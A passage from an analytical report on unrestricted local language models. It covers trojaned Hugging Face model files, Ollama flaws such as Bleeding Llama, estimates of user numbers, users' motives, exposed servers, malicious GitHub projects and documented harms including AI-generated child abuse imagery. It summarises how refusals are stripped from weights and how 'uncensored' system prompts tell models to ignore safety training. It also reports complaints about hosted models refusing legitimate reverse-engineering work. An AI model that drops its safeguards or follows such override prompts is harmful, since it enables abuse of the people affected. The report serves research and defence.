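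It is probably no accident that all five were supposedly unrestricted. Counts from 10a Labs suggest that such models likely make up less than a tenth of the GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, so two attackers would be unlikely to pick them by chance. Two is a small sample, but unrestricted models are an obvious choice for an attacker because, as Cornelißen points out, they seldom come from the laboratory that trained the original, so users have to trust whoever altered them. Users often have to trust a redistributor as well.

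A fake is also hard to recognize because honest redistributors normally keep the original's name on their copies. One of Mir2k's files had "Huihui" in its name, apparently after huihui-ai, a different account. The Mir2k account was new and had already created a dozen empty repositories named after models its owner expected laboratories to release. An experienced user might have noticed that, but someone searching from inside a runner could easily miss it.

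Virus scanning would not have helped much either. According to the documentation that Cornelißen cites, Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, and a 4-bit model with 8 billion weights takes almost 5 GB. Mir2k also compressed the trojan in one of the two files, and Düzgün warns that antivirus programs do not detect it in that form.

The attack required the user to run a line of code that the chatbot put at the start of every answer. This was a beginner's best protection, because a chatbot that does this looks broken and most people would probably ignore the code. But people normally get a Hugging Face model into Ollama by copying a command from a web page, so a beginner who has just done that may not find a second command suspicious.

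By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. A copy of one of timdedid's files was still available from Ollama, where it had 173 downloads. Cornelißen confirmed from its digital fingerprint that it was identical to the malicious original. Malware, like an unrestricted model, can remain available elsewhere after Hugging Face removes it.

Attackers also exploit the names of well-known companies. In May 2026 The Hacker News (2026) reported on a repository that posed as a privacy tool from OpenAI and included a Python script that installed a password stealer. It reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours, before the site disabled it. The attackers probably inflated those numbers to make it look trustworthy, so download counts are a poor guide for newcomers. Researchers found six more repositories with a similar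 script, most named after popular models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. The attack depended on the script, so someone who used a runner to download only the GGUF file would probably have avoided it.

### Flaws in the runners

Users also have to trust the runner itself, and in 2026 researchers found serious flaws in Ollama. The best known is "Bleeding Llama", which the security company Cyera disclosed in May. An attacker sends Ollama a GGUF file whose stated data size is larger than its actual size. When Ollama converts the file, it reads past the end of the data and copies whatever is next in the computer's memory into the new model. The attacker then has Ollama upload that model to their own server. The stolen memory can include conversations, passwords for other services and the instructions given to the model, according to Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026). Ollama fixed the flaw in version 0.17.1.

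The danger to home users depends on whether a stranger can reach their copy of Ollama over the network. Cyera writes that Ollama accepts connections from other computers by default, and estimates that about 300,000 copies are exposed to the internet. But according to The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026), the Windows desktop program accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Cyera may have had server installations in mind, since most of its advice is for companies. A beginner who installs the desktop program and leaves the settings alone is probably safe from this attack, but someone who follows a tutorial on using Ollama from a phone or a second computer may not be.

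Two other flaws affect the Windows desktop program. Ollama regularly checks for updates in the background, but its Windows version did not verify that an update came from the company. It also let the update server influence where on the disk the file was saved. An attacker who controlled the server's responses could plant a program that started every time the user logged in. The security company Striga reported both flaws in January 2026, and they were still unpatched when The Hacker News covered them in May.

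This attack is harder than it sounds because the attacker first has to redirect the victim's copy of Ollama to a false update server. The interim advice was to turn off automatic updates, which are on by default. But beginners also needed an update to fix Bleeding Llama, and with automatic updates off, they would have to remember to install it themselves.

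## How many people use unrestricted local models?

Nobody has counted the people who run unrestricted models at home. A model on a private computer sends no usage data to the person who altered it, the laboratory that trained it or the website it came from. Hugging Face publishes download counts for most models, but not how many people downloaded them. Any estimate has to be based on counts of models and downloads, with guesses for the rest. The figures for September 2025 suggest roughly one to four million people, probably nearer the lower end, but this depends on an untested assumption.

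### How many models there are

Three studies have counted unrestricted text models on Hugging Face. Sokhansanj and 10a Labs both searched mainly for words that suggest a model is unrestricted. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, also traced the other models and training data used to make each candidate. Huo gives a fourth figure, for models labelled "abliterated", the name of one technique for removing refusals.

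| Source | Covers uploads until | Repositories | What the count includes |
| --- | --- | ---: | --- |
| Lin and colleagues | 1 July 2025 | 11,598 | models that appear to lack safeguards, altered or not |
| Sokhansanj | 9 September 2025 | 8,608 | text models that match one of 18 search terms |
| 10a Labs | early March 2026 | 12,360 | originals, copies, blends and datasets uploaded since January 2024 |
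| Huo | May 2026 | over 6,000 | models labelled "abliterated" |

The three studies counted different things, so their results agree less than their totals make it seem. Lin and colleagues found more models than Sokhansanj, even though they stopped looking two months earlier. They included models that never had safeguards, and their method can identify a model even if its page contains none of the usual words.

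10a Labs has the most recent of the three totals, but it excluded everything uploaded before 2024, including the first wave of uncensored models from 2023. Two-thirds of the models it counted are compressed copies. Its total is also out of date, because accounts were uploading between 879 and 1,077 unrestricted models a month in early 2026. At that pace, the total would have passed 20,000 by December.

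Huo's figure was about 600 in 2024, so it grew tenfold in about two years. The total number of unrestricted models probably grew more slowly, because abliteration was new in 2024 and part of the increase must come from producers who would previously have retrained a model. Huo cites research by NCITE, an American counterterrorism research consortium, which found that abliterated models now outnumber those altered in other ways.

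By any of these counts, unrestricted models are a small share of the models people make from open weights. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports more than 300,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. 10a Labs' percentages imply that about 3,800 of its entries came from Qwen, little more than 1% of that total.

### Two very different download totals

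The number of models shows how active producers and redistributors are. Downloads are a better indicator of how many people use the models, because a model can be published without anyone downloading it, but the studies' download figures differ by a factor of four.

Sokhansanj added up 43.1 million downloads over the whole life of the 8,608 repositories. That is only slightly more than the 38.4 million that one ordinary model popular on home computers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had at the time. Lin and colleagues don't give a total, but they report an average of 15,461 downloads across their 11,598 models, which implies about 179 million. Their list is only a third longer than Sokhansanj's, so most of the difference must come from which models each list includes.

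Lin and colleagues started with 17,104 candidates. They found most of these by searching Hugging Face for 15 terms, such as "uncensored", "NSFW" and "lewd", and added others by searching for the names of 41 mainstream models. They then built a graph in which every model and training dataset is a point. A line joins two points if someone made one from the other, for example by retraining, blending or compressing it. A neural network classified each point from its own description and those of its neighbours. This can catch models that a keyword search misses. ToxicHermes, for instance, had no statement about safeguards on its page, but its maker had trained it on a dataset of toxic answers.

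The classifier was right about 98.9% of the models in a test set, but these were easy to classify. Half were tagged "uncensored" or listed in a directory of uncensored models, and the other half came from established organisations that described their safety training. A model whose page mentions neither uncensoring nor safety training is harder to classify, and the 98.9% figure is little guide to the classifier's accuracy on such models.

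The researchers also ran 84 of the models they had identified as uncensored. These answered 69% of harmful requests, compared with 23% for 22 models with safeguards. This is good evidence that models identified as uncensored usually do refuse less. But the researchers chose the sample to cover different ways of making such models, so it can't show what share of the total downloads were of models wrongly identified as uncensored.

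Mistakes and borderline cases affect the download total much more than the model count, because a few models account for most of the downloads. Over 92% of the models on the list had 10,000 downloads or fewer, so the average of 15,461 is not typical. The ten most popular models had 85 million downloads between them, almost half of the implied total.

Seven of those ten are ordinary models that nobody had altered to remove their refusals. Three are Mistral AI's own releases, including Mistral 7B, which leads the list with 20 million downloads. The other four are GPT-Neo and GPT-J models from the research group EleutherAI, which date from 2021, before developers routinely trained models to refuse. Lin and colleagues include all seven because they define an uncensored model as one without proper safeguards, whatever the reason. That definition suits a study of cybercrime, since criminals can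 misuse a model whether its refusals were removed or never existed. GPT-J reportedly powered WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals. But most people who download Mistral 7B are probably not looking for an unrestricted model.

Without those seven, the total falls from 179 million to about 107 million, which is still two and a half times Sokhansanj's figure. Some of the remaining gap may have the same cause, since another 15 models on the list had over a million downloads each and some of those may be ordinary too. The classifier also takes a model's relatives into account, so counting Mistral 7B as uncensored makes it more likely to count models derived from it. Lin and colleagues mention that the classifier misclassified Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which has had safety training, as uncensored. One such error with a popular model could add millions of downloads to the total.

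Different search terms could explain some of the gap in the other direction. "NSFW" and "lewd" would find erotic models that Sokhansanj's terms miss, and those models may be popular.

The figure of 43.1 million downloads seems the better starting point for estimating how many people seek out altered models, but it is also inexact. Hugging Face gave no download count for 837 of the repositories, and if those were as popular as the rest, the total would be about 48 million. But some of the downloads were probably of roleplay models that still refuse.

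The figure of 43.1 million downloads is also more than a year old. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that combined downloads of about 1,500 mainstream open text models grew from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion in March 2026. If downloads of unrestricted models grew anywhere near as fast, the current total is several times 43.1 million. 10a Labs has more recent data but counted only repositories.

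### What one download can mean

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for certain key files as a download. For many models the key file is a small settings file, so the count can rise even if nobody fetches the weights. The count also includes requests only for information about a file, such as whether it has changed. A program that checks for a new version each time it starts could therefore add a download every time.

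Hugging Face uses a different rule for GGUF files and counts each file separately. Someone who copies a whole repository with ten compressed versions of a model adds ten downloads, although Hugging Face notes that most people take only one file.

Even real downloads often come from the same people. A hobbyist may try a dozen models in a month and delete most of them. Sokhansanj points out that someone who rents a fresh cloud computer for each session has to download the model again.

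Other downloads come from automatic tests, which programmers set up to fetch a model whenever they change their code. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of the whole of Hugging Face, gives the example of vLLM, a program for running models on servers. Its tests download OPT-125M, a small Meta model that hardly anyone uses for anything else. Lambert and Brand warn that such traffic inflates the figures for small models in particular. Models for home computers are small, but programmers have little reason to choose an unrestricted one for routine tests, so the figures for unrestricted models may be less inflated than those for ordinary models.

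Some errors make the number of users look too small. One download to a company's server can supply thousands of people. Lin and colleagues cite Muah.AI, a hosted service built on uncensored models that reportedly has more than 14,000 active users. Those people don't run the model themselves, so they are not local users. But when friends share a model file on a memory stick, they are all local users, and Hugging Face counts only the original download.

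People also get models from sites other than Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to at least one of five other platforms. Sokhansanj considers Civitai, ModelScope and GitHub and concludes that they matter much less than Hugging Face, but does not discuss Ollama's registry. Far more of the GitHub projects that 10a Labs found mention Ollama than mention direct downloads from Hugging Face, so this omission could be important. The 43.1 million does not include people who install uncensored models from Ollama's registry.

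Hugging Face could answer part of this question. *Economies of Open Intelligence* uses cleaner download figures supplied by the site, which count at most one download per user, per model, per day. By that measure, the entire site had 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. The daily limit removes bursts of automatic requests, but a script that downloads one model every day still adds 365 downloads a year.

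The company also holds more detailed records. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes a paid service that gives large customers a log of every request for their models. Each entry has a scrambled code for the user or, if they were not logged in, for their internet address. A publisher can use these codes to estimate how many different people downloaded a model. Hugging Face could presumably do the same for all unrestricted models, but no such count is public. Although a family shares one address at home and one person can use several over a year, this count would be a much better estimate of the number of users than raw downloads.

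### A rough range

To estimate the number of users from downloads, we need to know how many downloads the average user accounts for. Nobody has measured this, so the range below is only an illustration. At ten downloads per person, 43.1 million downloads would mean 4.3 million people, and at fifty, 0.9 million.

Ratios of ten and fifty downloads per person are both plausible. If half the downloads are automatic and each person has downloaded five models, there are ten downloads per person. If four-fifths are automatic and each person has downloaded ten models, there are fifty. An enthusiast who has followed the field since 2023 could easily have downloaded far more than ten models, while someone who was just curious may have stopped after one.

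The table shows how the estimate changes with the download total and with the ratio.

| Download total | At 50 per person | At 10 per person |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Sokhansanj's count, 43.1 million | 0.9 million | 4.3 million |
| The same, with missing counts filled in, 48 million | 1.0 million | 4.8 million |
| Lin and colleagues' implied total without the seven ordinary models, 107 million | 2.1 million | 10.7 million |

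The estimate depends most on the assumed number of downloads per person. Raising that number from ten to fifty divides the estimate by five, while replacing Sokhansanj's total with the one from Lin and colleagues multiplies it by two and a half. There is no firm reason to consider only numbers between ten and fifty. With two downloads per person, Sokhansanj's total would mean more than 21 million people, and with a hundred it would mean about 430,000.

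The number of Hugging Face users makes the higher estimates hard to believe. In September 2026, Huang put the number of people who use the site for any purpose at 18 million. Downloading doesn't always require an account, so the number of people using unrestricted models could be higher than that, but 21 million would be very surprising. Even 4.3 million would be almost a quarter of the site's users, most of whom presumably use it for something else.

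Jan, a free chat program for local models, is the one runner for which both download and user figures are available. An unsigned note on the state of Jan lists 5.3 million downloads since January 2024 but only 137,000 monthly users, or about 39 downloads per user. If the same ratio held for unrestricted models, 43.1 million downloads would correspond to 1.1 million monthly users. The comparison is loose because program downloads may include updates, and the total still includes many people who tried Jan and gave it up. Jan's own website also gives a lower download figure, of over 4 million. Still, the comparison suggests that a ratio of ten downloads per active user may be too low.

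The number of users also depends heavily on whether they are counted by month or by day. About 10,000 people open Jan every day, about 7% of those who open it in a given month. If users of unrestricted models behave similarly, an estimate of one million monthly users would correspond to about 70,000 daily users.

These estimates are for September 2025, and growth since then could matter as much as the choice of ratio. If downloads of unrestricted models have grown sixfold, as downloads of mainstream models have, the range would be 5 to 26 million people. The upper end is again larger than Hugging Face's entire user base. The number of people has probably grown more slowly than downloads, because much of the growth in downloads likely comes from automatic systems and from existing users who download more. I estimate that the number of users today is in the low single-digit millions, but a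 figure outside that range would not contradict any measurement.

### How large the wider group of local users is

Everyone who runs an unrestricted model at home needs a runner, so the number of runner users is another check. Ollama is the only large runner with a recent public figure. Ollama's *all aboard open models* (2026), a company announcement from July, reported 8.9 million developers. The Next Web's *Ollama raises $65M as its open-model runner hits nearly 9M developers* adds that this is a monthly figure and that it was half as large in January.

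The upper estimate of 4.3 million people for September 2025 is therefore about the number who used Ollama in a month around the start of 2026. That is possible, because the downloads go back to 2023 and many people use other runners, but only if a very large share of local users had tried an unrestricted model. This is another reason to favour the lower half of the range.

Ollama does not explain how it identifies the 8.9 million people it calls developers. Many of them work for businesses, since Ollama reports that 85% of the 500 largest American companies use the program. The company also runs a cloud service for models too large for a personal computer, and it's unclear whether the 8.9 million includes people who use only that service.

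Here too, the number of installations is a poor measure of the number of people. The Next Web reports close to a million new installations a week. At that rate, half a year would add about 25 million, yet monthly users rose by only about 4.5 million between January and July. The weekly rate was probably lower at the beginning of the year, but even so, most installations must be on servers, replace earlier ones, or belong to people who stopped using the software.

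There is less data on LM Studio use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that an account called lmstudio-community, which repackages models for the program, received 16.4% of all downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the largest share of any account on Hugging Face. DeepSeek was next with 9.6%. So programs that run models on personal computers account for a substantial part of the site's downloads, but the percentage can't be converted into a number of people.

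Nobody has published the share of runner users who choose an unrestricted model. Ollama alone would have about 890,000 such users a month if the share were one in ten, and about 89,000 if it were one in a hundred. These guesses differ tenfold, while the low and high estimates based on downloads differ only about fivefold, so the runner figures are more useful for ruling out high estimates than for estimating the number of users.

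Many more people could use a small model than do, so hardware probably isn't what limits the number of users. At least half of the gamers in Valve's July survey had enough memory for one, and so do many people with ordinary laptops.

These estimates also leave out image generators, because Sokhansanj excludes them and Lin and colleagues looked only for models that generate text. Image generators could have many users. In a sample of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, *Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes 23% of downloads in 2025 to image generation and 20% to text generation. It doesn't report how many of the image models were unrestricted, and people also get such models from Civitai, so there is no sound way to add their users to the total.

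Far fewer people use unrestricted local models than hosted chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which have more than a billion users. The estimate of 0.9 to 4.3 million is about 0.1% to 0.4% of that number, and all of Ollama's monthly users are less than 1%. The estimate overstates regular use, because it includes people who tried an unrestricted local model once and never opened it again.

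## Who are the users, and what do they do with these models?

Researchers can observe users of unrestricted local models only where some of their activity becomes public, such as on forums, on badly secured servers and in published code. Hosted services keep records, so they offer a rough comparison. A general survey would not help much, because if there are four million users worldwide, a random sample of 10,000 people would include about five.

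### The reasons users give

The fullest account of users' motives comes from a study of r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. For *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) collected 52,518 posts from March 2023 to January 2025, sorted them by topic with software and read some of the most discussed threads closely. Members wanted control, privacy, low running costs and freedom from content filters.

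Members who wanted control mostly wanted a model that would not change unexpectedly. One complained that a company had updated its hosted model without notice and broken their work. On privacy, one objected to sending data to "some American company that's getting rich off my data", and another used a local model in therapy to keep patients' information confidential. Members disagreed about cost. One calculated that processing eight billion tokens at home had cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest hosted service. Another calculated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years before it cost less than using OpenAI's models.

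Except for the complaint about filters, these are reasons to run any local model, including one that still refuses requests. Members called the filters paternalistic, and one compared a filtered model to "a dull knife that can't cut". They used unrestricted models for horror stories and for erotic roleplay, in which the user and the model write a sexual story together in character. Some defended the roleplay as a safer alternative to conventional pornography.

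Lee and colleagues don't count how many members held each view. Their findings on motives come from 55 threads, chosen because they had the most comments, which favours subjects people like to argue about. The forum also attracts enthusiasts, and the data end before Heretic and Ollama's chat window appeared, so the study probably includes few of the less technical people who have started using these models since.

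People who run local models seem to confide in them. In a survey of 422 people by Zufferey and colleagues, summarized in *PrivacySIM* (2026), those who ran their own models reported sharing most kinds of personal data more often. They may feel safer, or they may have chosen a local model because they had something sensitive to discuss. Their trust may be partly misplaced. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) points out that running a model at home determines only where the computation happens. The software around the model may still copy a prompt, save it to disk or expose it to other programs, so someone else with access to the computer might read it.

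Hosted services have also begun to refuse some technical work. Prakash (2026), in *Local AI Weekly #9*, wrote in November that users of Anthropic's Claude Code were running into safety checks while decompiling software (turning a finished program back into readable code). Some users of OpenAI's Codex had received warnings or account restrictions for examining their own smart TVs. Prakash presents local models as the answer but gives no figure for how many people have switched. Those who do may get worse results, since the most advanced closed models are the ones getting good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Huo.

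Professionals describe other legitimate uses. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told Huo that models without guardrails can help catch criminals and do security research. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, said that police may use them to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Neither said how often anyone uses the models this way.

Some people object on principle to companies deciding what a model may say. Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, told Huo that having a very small number of companies make these decisions creates a "stifling intellectual climate". Weidmann also argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever. As a toolmaker, Weidmann is hardly a typical user, but people on r/LocalLLaMA make similar complaints about paternalism.

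Other users have motives they would not give in an interview. On the anonymous forum 4chan, people make and request fake nude pictures of real people who have not consented. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that posters there praise tools that generate images on their own computers and think less of commercial "nudify" services. Many posters ask someone else to make a picture for them, but few of these requests succeed, so the people who want such pictures appear to outnumber those able and willing to make them. The study does not cover people who run text models.

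### Roleplay on hosted services

Forum posts show what people talk about, which may differ from what they spend their time on. The best available proxy for time spent is data from the reseller OpenRouter. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed its records and found that roleplay accounted for about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models handled in mid-to-late 2025. Programming came second with 15–20%. Across all models on the service, including closed ones such as Claude, programming had grown to more than half of tokens by the end of that period, so customers seem to choose open models for roleplay in particular. The study suggests this is because open models often have fewer content filters.

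"Roleplay" covers far more than sex. Across open and closed models, nearly 60% of roleplay tokens carried the label "roleplaying games", 15.6% "writers' resources" and 15.4% "adult". The true adult share is probably higher. OpenRouter's software classifies about 0.25% of prompts and reads at most the first 1,000 characters of each, which in a roleplay may only describe the characters and setting. It also classifies only prompts from customers who agreed to this in return for a discount, and people who write sexual stories may be less willing to agree.

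The 52% is not a reliable guide to how people use unrestricted models at home, partly because it measures the amount of text rather than the number of users. A roleplay session can add a lot of text because the program normally resends the whole conversation to the model with each new message, so a few heavy users could account for much of the total.

The models used through OpenRouter also differ from those run on home computers. DeepSeek accounted for 43% of the tokens among the ten largest open-weight developers on OpenRouter, and most of its use was roleplay, casual chat and other entertainment. Its main models are far too large for a normal home computer. Programming made up 40–60% of the use of Qwen, the family that producers of unrestricted models now often start from. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that small models are the ones people most often run themselves, and that OpenRouter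 has no record of this use.

OpenRouter offered almost no unrestricted models, so most of this roleplay must have used ordinary ones. Many people who want interactive fiction are apparently satisfied with an open model that still refuses some requests. Those who run an unrestricted model at home may want stories that an ordinary model won't write, or may not want a company to keep a record of their chats.

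*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examined Reddit posts by users of Character.AI, another hosted service, where people talk to fictional characters. From intimate roleplay, some wanted explicitly sexual stories or a way to explore a fetish. Others wanted affection they lacked elsewhere, and one described having "experiences that I've never actually had", such as a partner's love and care. A local model could meet the same needs, but people who seek out a model without refusals may be more interested in explicit content than Character.AI's users.

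### Servers left open to the internet

Some people who run their own models accidentally let strangers use them. Ollama can accept requests from other computers, and it does not require a password. Anyone who scans the internet can find these open servers and list the models on them.

The security companies SentinelOne and Censys did this for 293 days. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, reports 175,108 servers in 130 countries. The most common models came from three ordinary families, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2. Most were small enough to fit on a home computer, and 72% of the versions the researchers identified, compressed and uncompressed, used 4-bit formats.

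At least 201 of the servers, or about one in 870, used a standard "uncensored" system prompt, an instruction to ignore safety training. This count is a lower bound. The researchers could read the system prompts of only about a quarter of the models, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026). They counted only standard templates, so they would have missed people who wrote their own instructions. More importantly, a model doesn't need such an instruction if someone has removed its refusals from the weights, so a server could run only unrestricted models and not be counted.

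The 201 may also include servers that run only ordinary models, since anyone can give an ordinary model a permissive prompt. A count of model names would be more useful, because unrestricted models usually have "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names, and open servers list their models to anyone who asks. SentinelOne gives no such count. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports another scan, in which none of the ten most common model names contains either word. But that scan recorded 26,087 different names, so unrestricted models could still be numerous further down the list.

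Carrier Management reports that 7.5% of the visible system prompts could enable harmful activity, including hacking, harassment, fraud and in some cases child sexual abuse material. This amounts to about 2% of all the models observed. These figures rest on a judgement about the instructions in the prompts, and the researchers did not see what anyone went on to ask the models.

It is also unclear how many of these servers are in people's homes. The studies of open servers used different methods and got very different results.

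| Study | When | Open Ollama servers | Share on home connections |
| --- | --- | ---: | --- |
| SentinelOne | 293 days, mostly in 2025 | 175,108 in total | 32% or 56%, depending on the classification |
| Xu and colleagues | February 2025 to February 2026 | 152,137 in total, about 13,000 on an average day | 14.5% of those with a registered network name |

SentinelOne's higher figure covers all networks that provide fixed internet lines, including business lines. Its lower figure groups telecom and residential networks together. Xu and colleagues looked up the name registered for each address, which often shows what kind of network it belongs to. Only 43% of the addresses had a name. Of these, 57% belonged to cloud and hosting companies, and 14.5% looked like home connections. Another 8% belonged to telecom companies, and some of those may also be homes. Many of the servers are probably in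 homes, but the evidence doesn't show that most are.

The totals also overstate the number of real users. Many internet providers change a household's IP address from time to time, so one computer can appear as several servers. In the scan by Xu and colleagues, 26% of the addresses appeared on only one day. Other servers are decoys that security companies set up to attract attackers. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) counted 21,100 servers on one day in September 2025, but only about 10,600 after removing those that looked like decoys.

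Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) report an even larger count in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, but it may be too high. They found 320,102 open AI services in April 2025, including 155,423 Ollama servers, while Xu and colleagues never found more than 16,821 Ollama servers on any one day that month. Hou and colleagues searched a commercial index of the internet instead of running their own scan, and the index may have kept many entries for servers that had already gone offline. They also list 28,445 copies of Jan, but they identified it partly by the word "Jan" in a page's title, which could match other websites.

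Many of the servers seem to be idle. The most common model in the scan by Xu and colleagues had only 135 million weights and was on about 6,400 of roughly 15,000 servers a day by January 2026. A model that small can hardly hold a conversation, so these servers were probably forgotten tests or decoys. Censys asked each of the 10,600 servers in its study what its purpose was and what its prompt said, and about 1,500 answered at least one question. The most common answers were the stock replies of ordinary assistants, but the ten largest groups of similar answers made up only about a third of the replies about prompts. The rest varied widely. One server quoted scripture, and many others were meant to help with mental health.

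Home users who leave a server open are unusual, because a normal installation of Ollama accepts no connections from other computers until the owner changes a setting, and most home routers block incoming connections. Xu and colleagues note that the version for Docker, a tool that programmers use to package software, is easier to expose. A beginner who installs a desktop app and chats with a model would not appear in any of these scans. The people who do appear know enough to set up remote access but have not secured it.

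The scans do support one assumption, that home users are hobbyists who download many models and use them now and then. SentinelOne found that servers on home and telecom networks held more models than average but were less likely to be running one.

### What 117 servers revealed

A few open servers also reveal what their users write. The llama.cpp program has a debugging page that shows the latest prompt, and its documentation warns against leaving this page on. In March 2025 the security company UpGuard (2025) found about 400 open llama.cpp servers at any one time, 117 of which showed their prompts publicly.

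Almost none of the servers were in serious use. On 50 servers the latest prompt was the same stock test question about quantum physics, and another 44 had no prompt. Most of the rest also showed signs of testing, such as boilerplate analyses of software flaws, quiz questions and public documents. Some of the test questions may not have come from the servers' owners. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran decoy Ollama servers for 84 days and found that strangers steadily sent them requests, most of them automated.

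The three servers with by far the longest prompts all ran chatbots for elaborate erotic roleplay, each with a different model of about 70 billion weights. UpGuard checked two of them once a minute for 24 hours and recorded 952 different messages. To estimate how many scenarios these covered, it compared the first 100 characters of each message, which usually came from the scenario's description. This gave 108 scenarios, the longest with 150 messages. Five involved sex with fictional children aged 7 to 12.

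This is the most direct evidence of what people do with models on private servers, but also the narrowest. It covers two servers on one day, so it cannot show how common erotic roleplay is among local users, let alone sexual content about children. Five of 108 scenarios is nearly 5%, but one person could have written all five, since UpGuard could not tell how many people were using each server. The servers may have been small services with many customers rather than private computers, because they handled 108 scenarios in a day and both were reachable from outside. The models were also too large for most home machines.

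The method also has gaps. Checking once a minute misses any message replaced before the next check. Two scenarios that start with the same words would count as one, while a small edit to the opening would make one scenario count as two. UpGuard doesn't say whether the models were unrestricted, although they evidently did not refuse these stories.

Even so, the three servers used for sexual roleplay had by far the longest prompts, while most of the 117 were idle or in testing. This fits the heavy use of open models for roleplay on OpenRouter, and it suggests that roleplayers write far more than their numbers would imply.

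### Programs that use unrestricted models

10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub that use unrestricted models and sorted them by purpose. General chatbots made up 37%, or about 600 projects. Security tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each, and the 92 projects for sexual roleplay and stories made up less than 6%. The rest included coding tools and specialized programs.

The document programs are a surprise, since summarizing or sorting files doesn't obviously require a model without refusals. 10a Labs does not explain why they use one. One possible reason is that an ordinary model might refuse to continue when it finds violence, drugs or sex in court records or medical files, and in an automated job that refusal is an error. Some programmers may also have copied a popular model's name from someone else's instructions without caring whether it was unrestricted.

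10a Labs judged 411 of the projects, or 25%, to be "explicitly malicious". This is the most alarming figure about the purposes of unrestricted models, but it is weaker than it sounds. The category covers programs designed for hacking, fraud or malware, as well as "content that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which is broad enough that it could include an erotic story generator. "Hacking" is also ambiguous, because security professionals use much the same tools to attack their clients' systems, with permission, and find weaknesses before criminals do.

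The label extends well beyond hacking tools. The study found 257 security tools and nine programs that generate malware. Even if all 266 were malicious, at least 145 of the 411 must come from other categories, such as chatbots.

The remaining 75% of the projects were "ambiguous", meaning that they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. 10a Labs reports no projects as harmless, so a program for writing horror stories would have to be classed as either ambiguous or malicious. As with the study's count of models, an AI did the sorting and no human checked it. The AI would have had to rely heavily on how programmers describe their own work, and some programmers like to make their work sound dangerous. For example, one GitHub user published two programs advertised as tools for hacking and generating malware, but their grand names don't show that they can do either.

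Some of the 411 projects are surely meant for crime, and some of the ambiguous ones may be too. But the 25% is a share of projects, not users, and most of these projects have few followers. Criminals also have good reason to keep their best tools off a public website. The figure is evidence that programmers openly publish at least some malicious tools built on unrestricted models, but it gives little idea of how many people use them.

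### Who remains invisible

The main kinds of use are similar across the sources, but their proportions differ. Fiction and sexual roleplay appear in the forum posts, on OpenRouter, on the busiest servers UpGuard studied and among the GitHub projects. Technical work, including security research, and general conversation are also common. Harmful purposes appear repeatedly, but the share of users who have them cannot be determined from any of the sources.

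The proportions differ so much because each kind of evidence overrepresents different activities. Roleplay accounts for half of the text that open models handle on OpenRouter, but sexual roleplay and stories account for only a twentieth of the GitHub projects. Someone who wants to process 10,000 documents usually has to write a program, while someone who wants to roleplay needs only a chat window, which every runner already provides.

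The largest group missing from this evidence is probably people who install a desktop app, try an unrestricted model, and never post about it or make their computer reachable from the internet. They may mostly ask the same everyday questions that people ask ChatGPT. People with the most to hide, such as criminals or patients with an embarrassing illness, are also largely missing. Huo mentions a few cases from extremist and criminal forums, but these involve people who chose to tell others what they were doing.

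Minors could also be using these models without anyone noticing. Forum posts, server scans and code repositories don't record ages, and OpenRouter's study classifies customers by billing country, not age. Children are less likely to have a way to pay for a hosted service, but a free local model removes that obstacle, and installing one through LM Studio requires no account or age check. A teenager with a gaming computer can therefore run an unrestricted model, but none of these sources can show how many do.

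## What harm has been traced to locally run models?

Harmless use of unrestricted models rarely leaves a trace, but a crime can produce a victim, a police file and a court case. Police and courts often record that "AI" was involved without naming the program or stating whether it ran on the offender's own computer, so even a conviction for a serious crime involving AI may not be evidence about local models. It therefore helps to grade each case by how firmly the evidence connects it to a local model.

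| Grade | What the evidence establishes |
| --- | --- |
| Identified | court documents or forensic evidence name a local model that someone had altered or extended to get around its limits |
| Probable | the circumstances point to a local model, but nobody has identified it in the particular case |
| Unidentified | someone used an AI tool, but it is unclear which one or where it ran |
| Claimed | someone said they had used such a model, or researchers demonstrated what one could do |

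The grade does not measure how bad the harm was. The scale excludes cases that involve a hosted service, even one that runs an unrestricted model, because the operator could have seen and blocked the requests.

Of the harms linked to local models, sexual images of children are the best documented. The evidence of harm from text models is much weaker, and a good deal of it concerns hosted services or rests on unverified claims.

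### Sexual images of children

The main figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to have them removed. Its analysts are legally allowed to view and keep the material. The charity's *Harm without limits* (2026) counts 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of realistic abuse in 2025. They came from 491 reports, compared with 193 the year before, according to the charity's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*.

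The total was only 14% higher than in 2024, but videos rose from 13 to 3,443, while still images fell from roughly 7,000 to 4,586. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025.

The foundation notes that its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports, which may partly explain these swings. Its analysts believe that offenders moved from still images to video when several open-source video generators came out in 2025, but the foundation does not record this systematically.

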